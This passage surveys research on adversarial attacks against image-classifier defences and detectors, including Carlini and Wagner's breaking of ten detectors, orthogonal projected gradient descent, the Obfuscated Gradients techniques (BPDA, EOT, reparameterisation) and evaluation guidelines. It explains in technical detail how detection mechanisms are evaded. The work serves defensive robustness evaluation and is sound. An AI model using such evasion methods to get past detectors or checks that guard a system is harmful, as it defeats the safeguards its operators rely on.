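The detector rejects an image that lies far from all of them, because its density is low. On MNIST this caught an attacker who didn't know about the detector. But on CIFAR-10, 80% of the adversarial examples had a higher density than the images they came from, so any cutoff that rejected one of these examples would also have rejected its original.

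To get past it on MNIST, the fully informed attacker adds a second penalty next to the usual loss:

$$\ell_2(x')=\max\big(-\log \text{KDE}(x')-\eta,\ 0\big),$$

where η is the median of −log KDE on the training set. The penalty disappears once the image looks at least as typical as half of the training images. Carlini and Wagner first found an ordinary adversarial example and then adjusted it until the detector accepted it, which let them use a different c for each phase. The mean distortion rose to 3.81, where people begin to notice the change. Keeping the training data secret did not help: an attacker who built the density estimate from a separate 5% of the data succeeded with the same distortion.

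PCA of the image also worked only on MNIST, because the border pixels of MNIST images are almost always black. The last 74 of the 784 principal components lie mostly on the border and account for less than 10⁻³⁰ of the variance. An ordinary attack brightens a few border pixels slightly, which puts weight on components that are absent from natural images. CIFAR-10 images have no such border, and the difference between natural and adversarial images disappeared there. On MNIST, an attacker can avoid detection by leaving the last components unchanged.

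### The dropout test

The detector that held up best runs the network L times with dropout on and measures how much its output varies:

$$U(x)=\frac{1}{L}\sum_{r=1}^{L}\|F_r(x)\|_2^2-\Big\|\frac{1}{L}\sum_{r=1}^{L}F_r(x)\Big\|_2^2.$$

U is 0 if every run gives the same probabilities, and 0.5 if half the runs give (1, 0) and half give (0, 1). Carlini and Wagner used 30 runs and rejected an image when U exceeded 0.02.

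Their first fully informed attack put U into G in place of the detector's score, and the detector still caught 60% of the adversarial examples. Someone who had stopped there would have reported a fairly good defence. But U comes from probabilities, so its slope varies too much for any fixed c. They therefore dropped U from the attack altogether. They drew K networks, each with its own fixed set of switched-off neurons, and added up the ordinary losses:

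$$\ell'(x')=\sum_{j=1}^{K}\ell_{Z_j}(x').$$

An image that all K networks label as t will probably get that label whichever neurons the detector switches off, so U stays small. This attack succeeded 98% of the time.

Carlini and Wagner describe the MNIST distortion of 3.68 for the dropout detector as the largest for any of the ten, although their figure for the density estimate is 3.81. The evidence that dropout is the better detector comes from CIFAR-10, where it increased the distortion about fivefold, to 1.1, and the density estimate was useless. They considered dropout the only one of the ten that they had not completely broken. Even so, a distortion of 1.1 spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image changes each colour value by only about 5 levels out of 255, which they describe as imperceptible.

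They think dropout helps because it forces even a fully informed attacker to find an adversarial example that works on many networks. That is about as hard as making one that transfers, which on CIFAR-10 takes roughly four times the usual distortion. When they attacked a dropout network trained on different MNIST data, 90% of the examples transferred with the method unchanged, and 98% did after a 15% increase in distortion.

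### What they asked of later evaluations

Carlini and Wagner recommend testing a detector with the strongest known attacks and on datasets besides MNIST. They say the designer should also build a differentiable function that is smallest when an image fools both the classifier and the detector, and show that a strong iterative attack fails when it tries to minimise this function. Reports should give both error rates and the true positive rate at 1% false positives, because a detector with 60% accuracy may be very useful or worthless depending on which mistakes it makes.

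They also ask designers to release their code. They had to reimplement seven of the ten detectors themselves, so some of the weaknesses found in tests with attackers unaware of the detector could in principle come from the reimplementation.

### When the two losses pull against each other

Most later attacks on detectors minimised a weighted sum, L(x') + λg(x'), where L is the classifier's loss for the target label and g is the detector's score. If λ is too large, the attack uses up its allowed distortion on lowering the detector's score while the classifier still labels the image correctly. Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021) call this perturbation waste in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*. They add that there may be no fixed λ that works, because the best balance can change during the search.

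Their simpler remedy, selective gradient descent, works on only one loss at a time. It lowers L until the classifier gives the target label and then lowers g, switching back whenever the label is lost. But if the gradients point in nearly opposite directions, each step undoes much of the previous one. Orthogonal projected gradient descent removes the part of each step that would affect the other loss. With a = ∇L and b = ∇g, it moves against

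$$\begin{cases} a-\dfrac{a\cdot b}{\|b\|^2}\,b & \text{if } C(x')\neq t,\\[2mm] b-\dfrac{a\cdot b}{\|a\|^2}\,a & \text{if } C(x')=t.\end{cases}$$

Suppose a = (1, 0) and b = (−0.8, 0.6). One selective step of length 1 lowers L by 1 and raises g by 0.8, and the next lowers g by 1 and raises L by 0.8. Together, the two steps lower each loss by 0.2, whereas two orthogonal steps of the same length lower each by 0.6.

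The formula printed by Bryniarski and colleagues has the projection the wrong way round, which leaves only a rescaled selective step. *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure* (2024) repeats the error. Implementers of the attack should follow the verbal description instead.

Opposed gradients occur in practice. In *A Few Large Shifts*, Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025) compared the gradient for misclassification with the gradient for suppressing part of their detector's score. The cosine between them was negative for 99.8% of images, and its median was −0.762, close to the −0.8 in the example.

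Bryniarski and colleagues attacked four detectors that no one had broken before. The table gives the success rates of targeted attacks at an L∞ limit of 0.01, with 5% false positives:

| Detector | Original evaluation | Selective | Orthogonal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypot | 2% | 99.8% | 100% |
| Dense Layer Analysis | at most 13% | 83% | 37.4% |
| Sensitivity Inconsistency | at most 9% | 91.1% | 93.1% |
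| Steganalysis | 3% | not run | 98.8% |

The orthogonal attack succeeded every time on all four detectors at the more usual limit of 8/255. The result for Dense Layer Analysis shows that the orthogonal step is not always the better choice. The attackers did not run a carefully tuned weighted sum on the same detectors, so the table can't show how much of the improvement comes from avoiding waste. For steganalysis, they replaced the original ensemble of classifiers with a small neural network, which they trained to get gradients.

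### Is detection any easier than classification?

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that a detector robust at distance ε can be turned into a classifier that is robust at ε/2 and has no option to reject. Here, a detector is robust on an image x at distance ε if it accepts x and labels it correctly, and if it either rejects or correctly labels every image within ε of x.

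Suppose an attacker has moved x to x̂, at most ε/2 away. The classifier runs the detector on x̂ and returns the label if the detector accepts. Otherwise it searches all images within ε/2 of x̂ for one that the detector accepts and returns the label of that image. The search always succeeds, because x is within ε/2 of x̂ and the detector accepts x. The image it finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from x, and the detector labels every accepted image within that distance correctly. The same argument shows why a code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

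For a neural network, the search means solving a non-convex problem exactly, which is intractable, so nobody can run this classifier at any useful size. Tramèr argues that record robustness would be surprising even in an unusable classifier, because the construction needs no additional training data and existing evidence suggests that robust classifiers lack data rather than computing power. For example, adversarial training already reaches 100% robust accuracy on its CIFAR-10 training images. He admits that nobody knows whether unlimited computation would help, so the theorem gives a reason to doubt a detector's results but cannot refute them.

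He applied this to 14 published detectors, and for 12 of them the reported results implied a classifier far more robust than any known. One CIFAR-10 detector had a reported robust accuracy of 75% at an L2 limit of 2.9, while the best classifier reached 30% at half that limit. The 12 included the detector based on local intrinsic dimensionality but not the "Odds are Odd" detector. Most of these detectors had been tested only against fixed attacks. Tramèr treats those results as estimates of the worst case, though some designers may not have meant to claim that much.

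One of the 12 did face adaptive attacks, with an L2 limit of 8.9 on MNIST. That limit is larger than the average distance from a digit to the nearest image of a different digit, so an attacker can often submit a real image of another digit, which no detector should reject.

For defences with certificates, the results match the theorem closely. A certified detector reached 37% at 8/255, and a certified classifier reached 39% at 4/255. But this agreement is weaker support than it looks, because unlimited computation helps with certification, since one could check every point around an image.

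### How designers test detectors in 2025 and 2026

Many of the main results still come from fixed attacks. *GradID* (2025) reports detecting at least 92.7% of adversarial examples from each of five standard attacks on CIFAR-10, and *Deep learning models are vulnerable, but adversarial examples are even more vulnerable* (2025) uses nine attacks with 200 examples each. Some designers also leave some attacks out of training. *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (2026) trains its detector on PGD examples and tests it on four other kinds. This measures how well the detector generalises, but none of those attacks is designed to evade it. In *Lessons Learned from Evaluating the Robustness of Defenses to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini says that a "hold out" set is not an adaptive attack.

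Tests against an informed attacker have become common too. The vision-language detector and *GraphRectify* (2026) were both tested this way. *USAD* (2026) runs PGD on the classifier's loss minus the detection statistic, with equal weight on the two terms, so its test may suffer from perturbation waste. *Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), which adds noise to medical images, argues that adaptive attacks will have difficulty because few perturbations remain effective under noise. The dropout detector relied on a similar assumption, and an attack that summed the loss over random networks evaded it.

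The gap between the two kinds of test can be very large. The detector of Yun and colleagues looks for inconsistencies between a network's layers. It scores an adversarial example from AutoAttack higher than an ordinary CIFAR-10 image 99.99% of the time. But at 8/255 with 5% false positives, its robust accuracy was 33.7% under orthogonal projected gradient descent and between 20.7% and 23.4% under a stronger attack, a weighted sum with three values of λ. Yun and colleagues also report a robust accuracy above 93% when an adversarially trained classifier is added. This figure covers only images that the classifier labelled correctly before the attack, so it isn't directly comparable with the 79% that Tramèr gives for the best classifier at 4/255. If it were an overall robust accuracy, it would call for the suspicion he recommends.

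Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Learning to Verify*, attacked each detector using that detector's own score. Four older kinds of detector let through 97% to 100% of successful adversarial examples at an L∞ limit of 8/255. Their own detector, a second network trained on attacks against itself, let through 51% to 57%. Without that training it let through 99.8% on CIFAR-10, so nearly all the benefit comes from a form of adversarial training.

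The detector had been trained only on L∞ attacks, and on CIFAR-10, 95.6% of the examples from an L2 attack with a limit of 3.0 got past it. That limit is generous, because changing every colour value by 8/255 gives an L2 distortion of only about 1.74. STL-10 images are larger, so the same limit allows less change per pixel, and 37.6% of the examples got past the detector.

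## Nine defences of 2018 and the problem of misleading gradients

An attacker who knows about a detector can usually add its score to the loss and follow the combined gradient. This approach fails if part of the defence has no gradient, or has one that points in a useless direction. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, by Anish Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, tested nine new defences from the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). Seven relied on such gradients, which the paper calls obfuscated, and their designers had mistaken the failure of gradient-based attacks for robustness. The paper's new attacks broke six of the seven completely and one partly.

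### How the study chose and tested the defences

ICLR accepted 13 papers on defences that year, according to the authors' conference talk on *Obfuscated Gradients*. The study covers those that claimed robustness against white-box attackers without offering a proof. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner left out two papers with certificates and one that claimed robustness only against black-box attackers. (That should leave ten, and they do not explain the difference.)

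"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" tested each defence under the threat model in that defence's own paper, including its distortion limit. Perturbations above that limit would often have fooled a defence more easily, but would not have shown that the original claim was wrong. If a defence makes random choices, the white-box attacker knows their probabilities but not their outcomes.

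"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" ran untargeted attacks on the whole test set for MNIST and CIFAR-10. For ImageNet it used 1,000 random images and a random target label for each, because an untargeted attack can succeed by getting a German shepherd classified as a Doberman. If a team had tested its defence on both MNIST and a larger dataset, the paper attacked only the version for the larger dataset.

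The table compares their results with the designers' claims. It covers each defence on its own, even where the designers also combined it with adversarial training. The claim for Defense-GAN comes from *The Robust Manifold Defense* (2017) by Jalal, Ilyas and colleagues, who later attacked Defense-GAN themselves. A dash means the study gives no comparable claim.

| Defence | Dataset | Limit | Claimed robust accuracy | Under the new attack |
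|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | L∞, 0.031 | 50% | 0% |
| Input transformations | ImageNet | L2, 0.005 per pixel | over 60% | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | CIFAR-10 | L∞, 0.031 | – | 5% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | CIFAR-10 | L∞, 0.031 | – | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | L∞, 0.031 | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | L∞, 0.031 | 46% | 9% |
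| Defense-GAN | MNIST | L2, 0.005 per pixel | 96% | 55% |
| Adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | L∞, 0.031 | 46% | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | L∞, 0.015 | 16% | 15% |

### Three ways to lose the gradient

Gradient masking arose during training in distilled networks, but it followed from the design in seven of the nine defences of 2018. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner introduced the term "obfuscated gradients" for masking by design. They found three causes and used a different technique against each.

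Several of the defences put a preprocessor g in front of an ordinary classifier f, so that f labels g(x) instead of x. The preprocessor should remove the perturbation and otherwise leave the image much as it was, so g(x) ≈ x. If g rounds or compresses the image, the gradient of g is zero or undefined. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner call such gradients shattered. Numerical errors can also shatter a gradient.

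Their remedy is backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the image forward through the real defence, but treats g as the identity function, whose slope is 1, when computing the gradient:

$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\Big|_{x=\hat x}\approx \nabla_x f(x)\Big|_{x=g(\hat x)}.$$

In practice, the attacker preprocesses the image and takes the classifier's ordinary gradient at the result. If the identity is a poor match for the troublesome layer, the attacker can use another smooth function that behaves roughly like that layer. The approximation makes each step slightly wrong, so the attack needs more steps.

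The two-pixel example from the first section shows why a wrong gradient can be good enough for an attack. Suppose both pixels start at 0.5 and the defence rounds each pixel to the nearest multiple of 0.1. The true gradient is zero, but BPDA gives (3, 4), the gradient of the undefended classifier. Moving 0.19 in that direction gives a perturbation of (0.114, 0.152). The defence rounds the pixels to 0.6 and 0.7, a perturbation of (0.1, 0.2), so the margin becomes −1 + 0.3 + 0.8 = 0.1 and the label changes. Without the defence, the attacker would have had to move 0.2, so the rounding makes this image slightly less robust.

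The attack must use the real layer on the forward pass. When Athalye, Carlini and Wagner used the smooth function on both the forward and backward passes, their attack on PixelDefend failed completely and their attack on thermometer encoding became many times less effective.

Randomised defences give stochastic gradients. If the network drops random neurons or shifts the image by a random amount, each run gives a different gradient, and a single one can be misleading. The remedy is expectation over transformation (EOT), which Athalye had introduced with other colleagues in 2017. The attacker averages over the random transformations t:

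$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\big[f(t(x))\big]=\mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\big[\nabla_x f(t(x))\big]\approx\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\nabla_x f(t_i(x)).$$

Suppose the slope for one pixel is +1 in 60% of runs and −1 in the other 40%. An attacker who uses a single run moves the pixel the wrong way 40% of the time. Averaging 25 runs reduces this to about 15%. The attack on the dropout detector also summed over random networks, but it used the same networks at every step, whereas EOT draws new ones each time.

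The third cause is depth. Some defences run an optimisation of their own on every image before classifying it. Each round feeds the next, so the whole computation is like an extremely deep network, and its gradient can shrink to almost nothing or grow beyond use. Here the attacker can use reparameterisation, which means searching over a different variable z with x = h(z). The function h has to be differentiable and produce only images that the defence leaves alone:

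$$g(h(z))=h(z)\ \text{ for all } z,\qquad\text{so}\qquad f(g(h(z)))=f(h(z)).$$

The long computation g has dropped out, and the gradient has to pass only through f and h.

### Thermometer encoding

*Thermometer Encoding* (Buckman, Roy and colleagues, 2018) reported the largest improvement, from 50.00% to 79.16% in the best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the strongest known white-box attack. The defence follows from an argument by Goodfellow, one of its designers, that networks are fragile because they behave largely linearly. If so, giving the network an input that is not linear in pixel brightness might help.

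The encoding replaces each pixel value x by a list of l zeros and ones:

$$\tau(x)_k=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } x>k/l,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}\qquad k=1,\dots,l.$$

With ten levels, the thresholds are 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. A pixel value of 0.66 exceeds the first six, so its encoding is 1111110000, like the column of a thermometer.

Raising the pixel to 0.69 leaves the encoding unchanged, but at 0.71 the seventh entry jumps from 0 to 1. Each entry therefore has zero slope except at its own threshold, where its slope is undefined. Let v_k be the slope of the loss with respect to entry k. The slope of the loss with respect to the pixel is the sum of each v_k times the slope of entry k. Away from the thresholds, this sum is zero however sensitive the network is to its encoded input.

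Buckman and colleagues knew that ordinary gradient descent could not work on thermometer-encoded inputs, so they built an attack that could, logit-space projected gradient ascent (LS-PGA). Under this attack, thermometer encoding alone gave 50% robust accuracy at ε = 0.031. Also training the network on adversarial examples from seven steps of LS-PGA raised robust accuracy to 80%.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner used BPDA with the stand-in

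$$\hat\tau(x)_k=\min\big(\max(x-k/l,\,0),\,1\big).$$

For 0.66 this gives 0.56, 0.46, 0.36, 0.26, 0.16, 0.06 and four zeros. Each of the first six values rises at the same rate as the pixel, so its slope is 1, and the last four have slope 0. The estimated slope for the pixel is now v₁ + v₂ + … + v₆, which is usually not zero. (In print, the paper recovers τ by rounding these values down, which would turn all ten into 0. Rounding up gives the correct encoding.)

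The stand-in is crude because its slopes don't match the entries an attacker can change. If the pixel is at 0.68, an attacker with a limit of 0.031 can switch on the seventh entry by raising the pixel above 0.7, but the stand-in has zero slope for that entry. It has a nonzero slope for the first entry, which the attacker can't change. The attack probably works because all the entries for one pixel describe the same brightness, so changing them tends to move the loss in the same direction.

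Without adversarial training, the thermometer network's accuracy fell to 1% at ε = 0.015 and to 0% at 0.031, no better than an ordinary network. The adversarially trained version reached 80% against LS-PGA, as its designers had reported, but only 30% against BPDA. Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network, which has no encoding, kept 47% at the same limit. The encoding had made adversarial training less effective, which Athalye, Carlini and Wagner attribute to training on LS-PGA, an attack too weak to prepare the network for BPDA. Mądry and colleagues had seen a similar effect when they trained networks on FGSM examples.

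The designers already had evidence against the 80% figure. When they generated adversarial examples against an ordinary adversarially trained network and tested the thermometer network on them, its accuracy fell to 67%. A white-box attacker can also transfer adversarial examples, so the robust accuracy was at most 67%.

### Defences that transform the image or add randomness

Chuan Guo and colleagues tested five input transformations for cleaning an ImageNet photograph before classification: cropping and rescaling, reducing the number of brightness levels, JPEG compression, total variance minimisation and image quilting. The last two were their main proposals. Total variance minimisation drops random pixels and fills them in smoothly. Quilting rebuilds the photograph from small patches of unperturbed images. The best versions kept more than 60% accuracy under the strongest attack in the original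 evaluation.

Each transformation fell to one of the techniques above or to two together. EOT was enough for cropping and rescaling, and BPDA with the identity function for the brightness levels and JPEG compression. Total variance minimisation and quilting are both random and non-differentiable, so they needed EOT and BPDA. The attack reached its target label every time, at the smallest distortion that Guo's group had considered. (The study gives this limit as 0.005 in its summary of results but as a root-mean-square change of 0.05 in the text.)

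Stochastic activation pruning switches off random neurons in every layer, with probabilities that depend on how active they are. Its designers tested it only with attacks that take a single gradient step and so get a single random draw. An iterative attack averages out some of the randomness because it gets a new draw at each step. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner summed ten gradients at every step and reduced the accuracy to 9% at ε = 0.015 and to 0% at 0.031. They also had to repair the gradient calculation, which divided by numbers close to zero and produced enormous values.

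A randomised defence may label the same image correctly on one run and wrongly on the next, so the attack's success rate depends on what counts as a success. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner also used a rule that favours the defender, under which the attack succeeds only if the network is wrong in all ten runs. Even under this rule, accuracy at a perturbation size of 0.031 was below 10%.

Cihang Xie and colleagues defend a network by enlarging each 299 × 299 photograph to a random size of up to 330 × 330 and placing it at a random position in a 331 × 331 frame. Their strongest attack optimised a perturbation against a small fixed set of these combinations of size and position, and the network still classified 32.8% of the photographs correctly. They rejected an attack on many more combinations as "computationally impossible" and wrote that it might not converge.

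The possible sizes and positions give 12,528 patterns. Using all of them at every step would be slow, but EOT needs only a sample. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner found that the original attack had overfitted to its fixed set of patterns. By drawing new patterns throughout the attack, they reached every target label and reduced the accuracy to 0%, even under the ten-out-of-ten rule. RobustML, a website that tracks such claims, lists a much higher claim for the same paper, 86% at ε = 10/255. That figure is probably for a more robust underlying network than the one in this attack.

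### Defences that redraw the image

PixelDefend and Defense-GAN are based on the assumption that adversarial examples differ statistically from natural images. Before classification, both use a generative model, a network that has learned what natural images look like, to replace the input with a more typical image.

PixelDefend searches near the input for the image to which its model assigns the highest probability, choosing pixel values one after another. Its designers claimed 46% accuracy with an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier. They dismissed attacks on the whole system because differentiating through the search would take too much computation and the gradient would vanish. BPDA avoids both problems by running the search forward but treating it as the identity function when computing the gradient. This attack reduced the accuracy to 9%. Adding PixelDefend to an adversarially trained classifier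 gave no more robustness than adversarial training alone.

Defense-GAN uses a generator G, which turns a short list of numbers z into an image. To classify x, the defence looks for the z whose image is closest to x and labels that image instead:

$$f\big(G(z^*)\big),\qquad z^*=\arg\min_z\|G(z)-x\|.$$

The search uses many steps of gradient descent from several random starts. The designers had attacked the whole procedure by differentiating through those steps. With no limit on distortion, the Carlini–Wagner attack changed the label for only 30% of images on the most vulnerable model and for under 5% on the strongest. An attacker with no limit can replace an image of a 3 with an image of a 7, so the low success rate pointed to a fault in the attack.

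Reparameterisation suits this defence well, because G(z) can serve as h(z). Athalye, Carlini and Wagner minimised

$$\|G(z)-x\|_2^2+c\,\ell\big(G(z)\big),$$

where ℓ is small when the classifier gives a wrong label. Every image in this search comes from the generator, so a perfect Defense-GAN would leave it unchanged. The attack always succeeded, at a mean distortion of 0.0027 per pixel, compared with 0.0019 for an undefended classifier. In ordinary L2 units these are about 2.1 and 1.5. Adversarial examples therefore exist among the images that the generator itself can produce, which undermines the assumption behind the defence.

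But these adversarial examples mostly failed against the real Defense-GAN. Its search is imperfect and ends at a slightly different image, which the classifier often labels correctly, so some of the defence's robustness came from its own errors. A second attack, which used BPDA, reduced accuracy to 55%. At ICML that summer, Carlini and his colleagues listed Defense-GAN among the defences they invited others to break.

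In the July 2019 version of their paper, Jalal and colleagues did so by combining the two ideas. They searched for a generated image that keeps its wrong label when noise moves it a little:

$$\max_z\ \mathbb{E}_{u}\Big[L\big(C(G(z)+\sigma u),\,y\big)\Big]\quad\text{such that}\quad \frac{\|G(z)-x\|_2}{784}\le 0.0051.$$

Here C gives the classifier's logits, u is a random unit vector, σ sets the size of the noise and L is the largest wrong logit minus the correct one. The noise presumably has much the same effect as the errors of Defense-GAN's search, so an image that still fools the classifier after the noise is added tends to fool it despite those errors too. Accuracy fell to 3% with the settings that Athalye, Carlini and Wagner had used and to 5% with the designers' own.

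Both attacks had a high distortion limit. Multiplying 0.0051 by MNIST's 784 pixels gives an ordinary L2 distortion of 4.0, slightly more than the 3.81 at which Carlini and Wagner thought people begin to notice changes to a digit. The 3% is therefore not comparable with robust accuracies measured at the more usual MNIST limit of 1.5.

### A detector that was never meant as a defence

Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) describes how the distances to an input's nearest neighbours grow. Let rᵢ be the distance from x to its i-th nearest neighbour in a batch of ordinary images, measured in one layer of the network. The estimate from k neighbours is

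$$\text{LID}(x)=-\left(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\log\frac{r_i}{r_k}\right)^{-1}.$$

Neighbours at distances 1, 2 and 4 give a local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) of about 1.4, while distances of 3.5, 3.8 and 4 give about 16. Xingjun Ma and colleagues found much higher values for the adversarial examples they tested than for ordinary images. They trained a simple classifier to tell the two apart using the LID values from all the layers.

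They also tried an informed attack, which added a penalty for high LID to the usual loss, and it never succeeded. The gradient of LID depends on the distances to the image's current neighbours, so it no longer applies once the image moves and other images become its neighbours. The attack got stuck for this reason, so its failure did not show that the detector was hard to evade.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner generated high-confidence adversarial examples (with a large κ) without using any knowledge of the LID detector. With ε = 0.015, these reduced the classifier's accuracy to 2%, and the detector accepted 97% of them, compared with 98% of unaltered images.

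Ma's group said they had intended LID only as a way to study the properties of adversarial examples, not as a defence, so it is unfair to count it as a failed defence in quite the same sense as the others. The result still matters for their scientific claim, because a high LID may be a property of the examples that certain attacks produce and not of adversarial examples in general.

### The two claims that stood

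Athalye, Carlini and Wagner could not reduce the robust accuracy of the adversarially trained network below what Mądry and colleagues had claimed. Their attack left it at 47%, compared with the 45.8% that Mądry's group had measured with 20 steps of PGD. They found no sign of obfuscated gradients and noted that Mądry's group had checked for all the warning signs described below. A later standard test gives a lower figure for this kind of training, but the drop is far smaller than for the other defences.

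"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" notes that other researchers had found adversarial training hard to carry out on ImageNet, and that training only on L∞ perturbations gives limited protection against other kinds.

Cascade adversarial training, by Taesik Na and colleagues, tries to save computation. It first trains one network and attacks it with iterative methods. A second network then trains on the resulting adversarial examples and on others from fast one-step attacks. The training also pulls the logits of each image and its adversarial version closer together. The defence has only about 15% robust accuracy at ε = 0.015, while Mądry's training reaches over 70% at the same ε. Although the defence is weak, the paper's claim held up because Na's group had used the Carlini–Wagner attack and reported the poor result.

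### The defenders' side

According to the talk on *Obfuscated Gradients*, the seven teams made a serious effort to evaluate their defences, and evaluation takes up about half of most of the papers. Four of the nine teams had released complete source code by the time the study appeared.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner reproduced the original results with the original attacks, then showed their own results to the designers. The study includes a few comments from those exchanges. Besides the point about LID, one comment is that the quilting defence may be stronger against an attacker who doesn't know exactly how the quilting works. This is a weaker threat model, because it depends on keeping part of the defence secret, but a company that runs a classifier on its own servers might accept it. None of the teams seems to have published a rebuttal.

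In the talk, the attackers also answer two broader objections. The first is that they often broke the parts of a defence separately and never the whole. They concede this, but reply that a combination of weak defences is rarely much stronger than its best part unless there is reason to think the parts cover each other's weaknesses. The second is that they mostly did not test the defences together with adversarial training. They concede this too, but point out that some combinations do worse than adversarial training alone. This was true of thermometer encoding, but that is a single case, and adding PixelDefend neither helped nor hurt.

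### Five warning signs

Some designers break the gradient on purpose and others without noticing. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner list five observations that suggest it has happened:

1. A one-step attack succeeds more often than an iterative one. The iterative attack can do everything that the one-step attack does, so it has probably got stuck.
2. A black-box attack succeeds more often than a white-box one, although the white-box attacker could have used the black-box attack.
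3. An attack with no limit on distortion fails on some images.
4. Random sampling finds adversarial examples within the limit, for instance after 100,000 tries, where gradient-based attacks find none.
5. A much larger distortion limit does not lead to much more success.

All five signs are cases in which an attacker with more information or more freedom does no better, or an unguided search beats a guided one. Neither can happen if the attack works properly. Two defences showed these signs in their designers' own evaluations. Thermometer encoding showed the second, with 67% accuracy under a transfer attack and 80% under the white-box attack, and Defense-GAN showed the third. These checks take little effort because they don't require a new attack.

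The signs show that an attack is too weak, but an attack may still be too weak without them. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner warned that the list might not cover every case. Other researchers soon treated it, or parts of it, as a test that a defence could pass. For example, *Defense Through Diverse Directions* (Bender, Li and colleagues, 2020) describes comparing black-box with white-box attacks as the typical way to tell real robustness from obfuscated gradients.

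Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, cite eight papers that used the five signs in this way and present a counterexample. Parametric noise injection (PNI) adds random noise to a network's weights or to the outputs of its layers,

$$\tilde v_i=v_i+\alpha_i\,\eta,\qquad \eta\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2),$$

where σ follows the spread of the values v, and the network learns the scale αᵢ during adversarial training. Its designers had reported that it showed none of the five signs.

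Popovic and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks, a common architecture for image classification, on 100 ImageNet classes, with and without PNI. They then attacked them with ten steps of PGD and five random restarts, first in the ordinary way and then with EOT, averaging 25 gradients at each step. The table gives their results for the version with one noise scale per layer of weights:

| Network | Accuracy on unaltered images | Under PGD | Under PGD with EOT |
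|---|---|---|---|
| ε = 2/255, without PNI | 82.90% | 65.44% | – |
| ε = 2/255, with PNI | 83.16% | 70.26% | 62.70% |
| ε = 4/255, without PNI | 78.12% | 50.94% | – |
| ε = 4/255, with PNI | 82.02% | 60.60% | 44.50% |

At ε = 4/255, PNI appears to add almost 10 percentage points of robust accuracy under ordinary PGD. Under PGD with EOT, the network with PNI is more than 6 points less accurate than the one without noise. Averaging would not change the attack on a network without noise, because all 25 gradients would be identical. Popovic and colleagues tested 16 combinations of network, noise and ε, including some with a second architecture and all 1,000 ImageNet classes. In all 16, PNI raised accuracy under PGD and lowered it under PGD with EOT.

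PNI also raised the accuracy on unaltered images every time. Adversarial training usually lowers this accuracy, so the noise may have weakened the attack during training as well as testing. The network would then have trained on weaker adversarial examples, as the thermometer network did. Popovic and colleagues do not test this explanation.

Their counterexample is incomplete, because they rely on the PNI designers' paper for the absence of the five signs and do not report running all five checks on their own ImageNet networks. Their results do rule out the first sign, since PGD always succeeded more often than FGSM. The logical point still holds, because noise can moderately weaken every gradient-based attack without reversing their order. Iterative attacks then still beat one-step attacks and success still grows with ε, but all the measured accuracies are too high.

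Popovic and colleagues recommend testing any randomised defence with an EOT attack as well, and warn that even this may miss some cases. EOT helps only if randomness hides the gradient. If a defence hides it in some other way, the evaluator has to find the cause and design an attack that accounts for it.

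## The 2019 evaluation guidelines and thirteen defences attacked in 2020

Designers can use the five warning signs to spot a weak attack, but they also need to know how to build a strong one. In February 2019, Carlini and eight colleagues published guidelines for the whole evaluation in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*. The group included Athalye, who with Carlini had broken the defences of 2018, and Papernot and Goodfellow, who had helped to design defensive distillation and thermometer encoding. Their guidelines replaced a web page, *Recommendations for Evaluating Adversarial Example Defenses*, which Carlini (2018) had based on a conference talk.

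### Why evaluate, and against whom

Carlini and colleagues give three reasons for testing a network against an attacker. Someone may want to fool it, for example to get spam past a filter. An engineer may want to know how badly a system can fail even if nobody attacks it. A researcher may want to compare networks with people, who are much harder to fool with small changes to an input. The reason affects the design of the test. The maker of a spam filter might assume that spammers can't see the network, but that assumption wouldn't suit a study of a self-driving car's worst case.

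Whatever the reason for building a defence, its designer has to state a threat model. Without one, the claim of robustness is either impossible to refute by experiment or trivial to refute, because an attacker with no limits can replace the whole image or alter the network's weights.

The threat model should assume that the attacker knows how the defence works, an assumption cryptographers call Kerckhoffs' principle. A defence may still have secrets, like a cryptographic key, if the defender can easily replace them and an attacker can't work them out from the network's outputs. Random numbers newly drawn for each image meet both conditions. A fixed secret vector added to the network's output fails the second, because an attacker can recover it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one.

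The most important part of the evaluation is the adaptive attack, which is designed for the particular defence being tested. Researchers developed the standard attacks and their default settings on earlier networks, so there is a good chance that they will work badly on a new one. Attack designers also have to guard against their own mistakes, because an error in the attack makes the defence look better. In most experiments an error makes the result worse, which prompts the experimenter to look for it.

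According to the guidelines, there is no justification for studying an attacker who doesn't know about the defence. Carlini and Wagner had included one in their study of ten detectors, but only to show that some detectors failed even against this attacker. They later regretted not making this clear, and asked other researchers not to cite their paper to justify such tests.

### The main checks and the reasons for them

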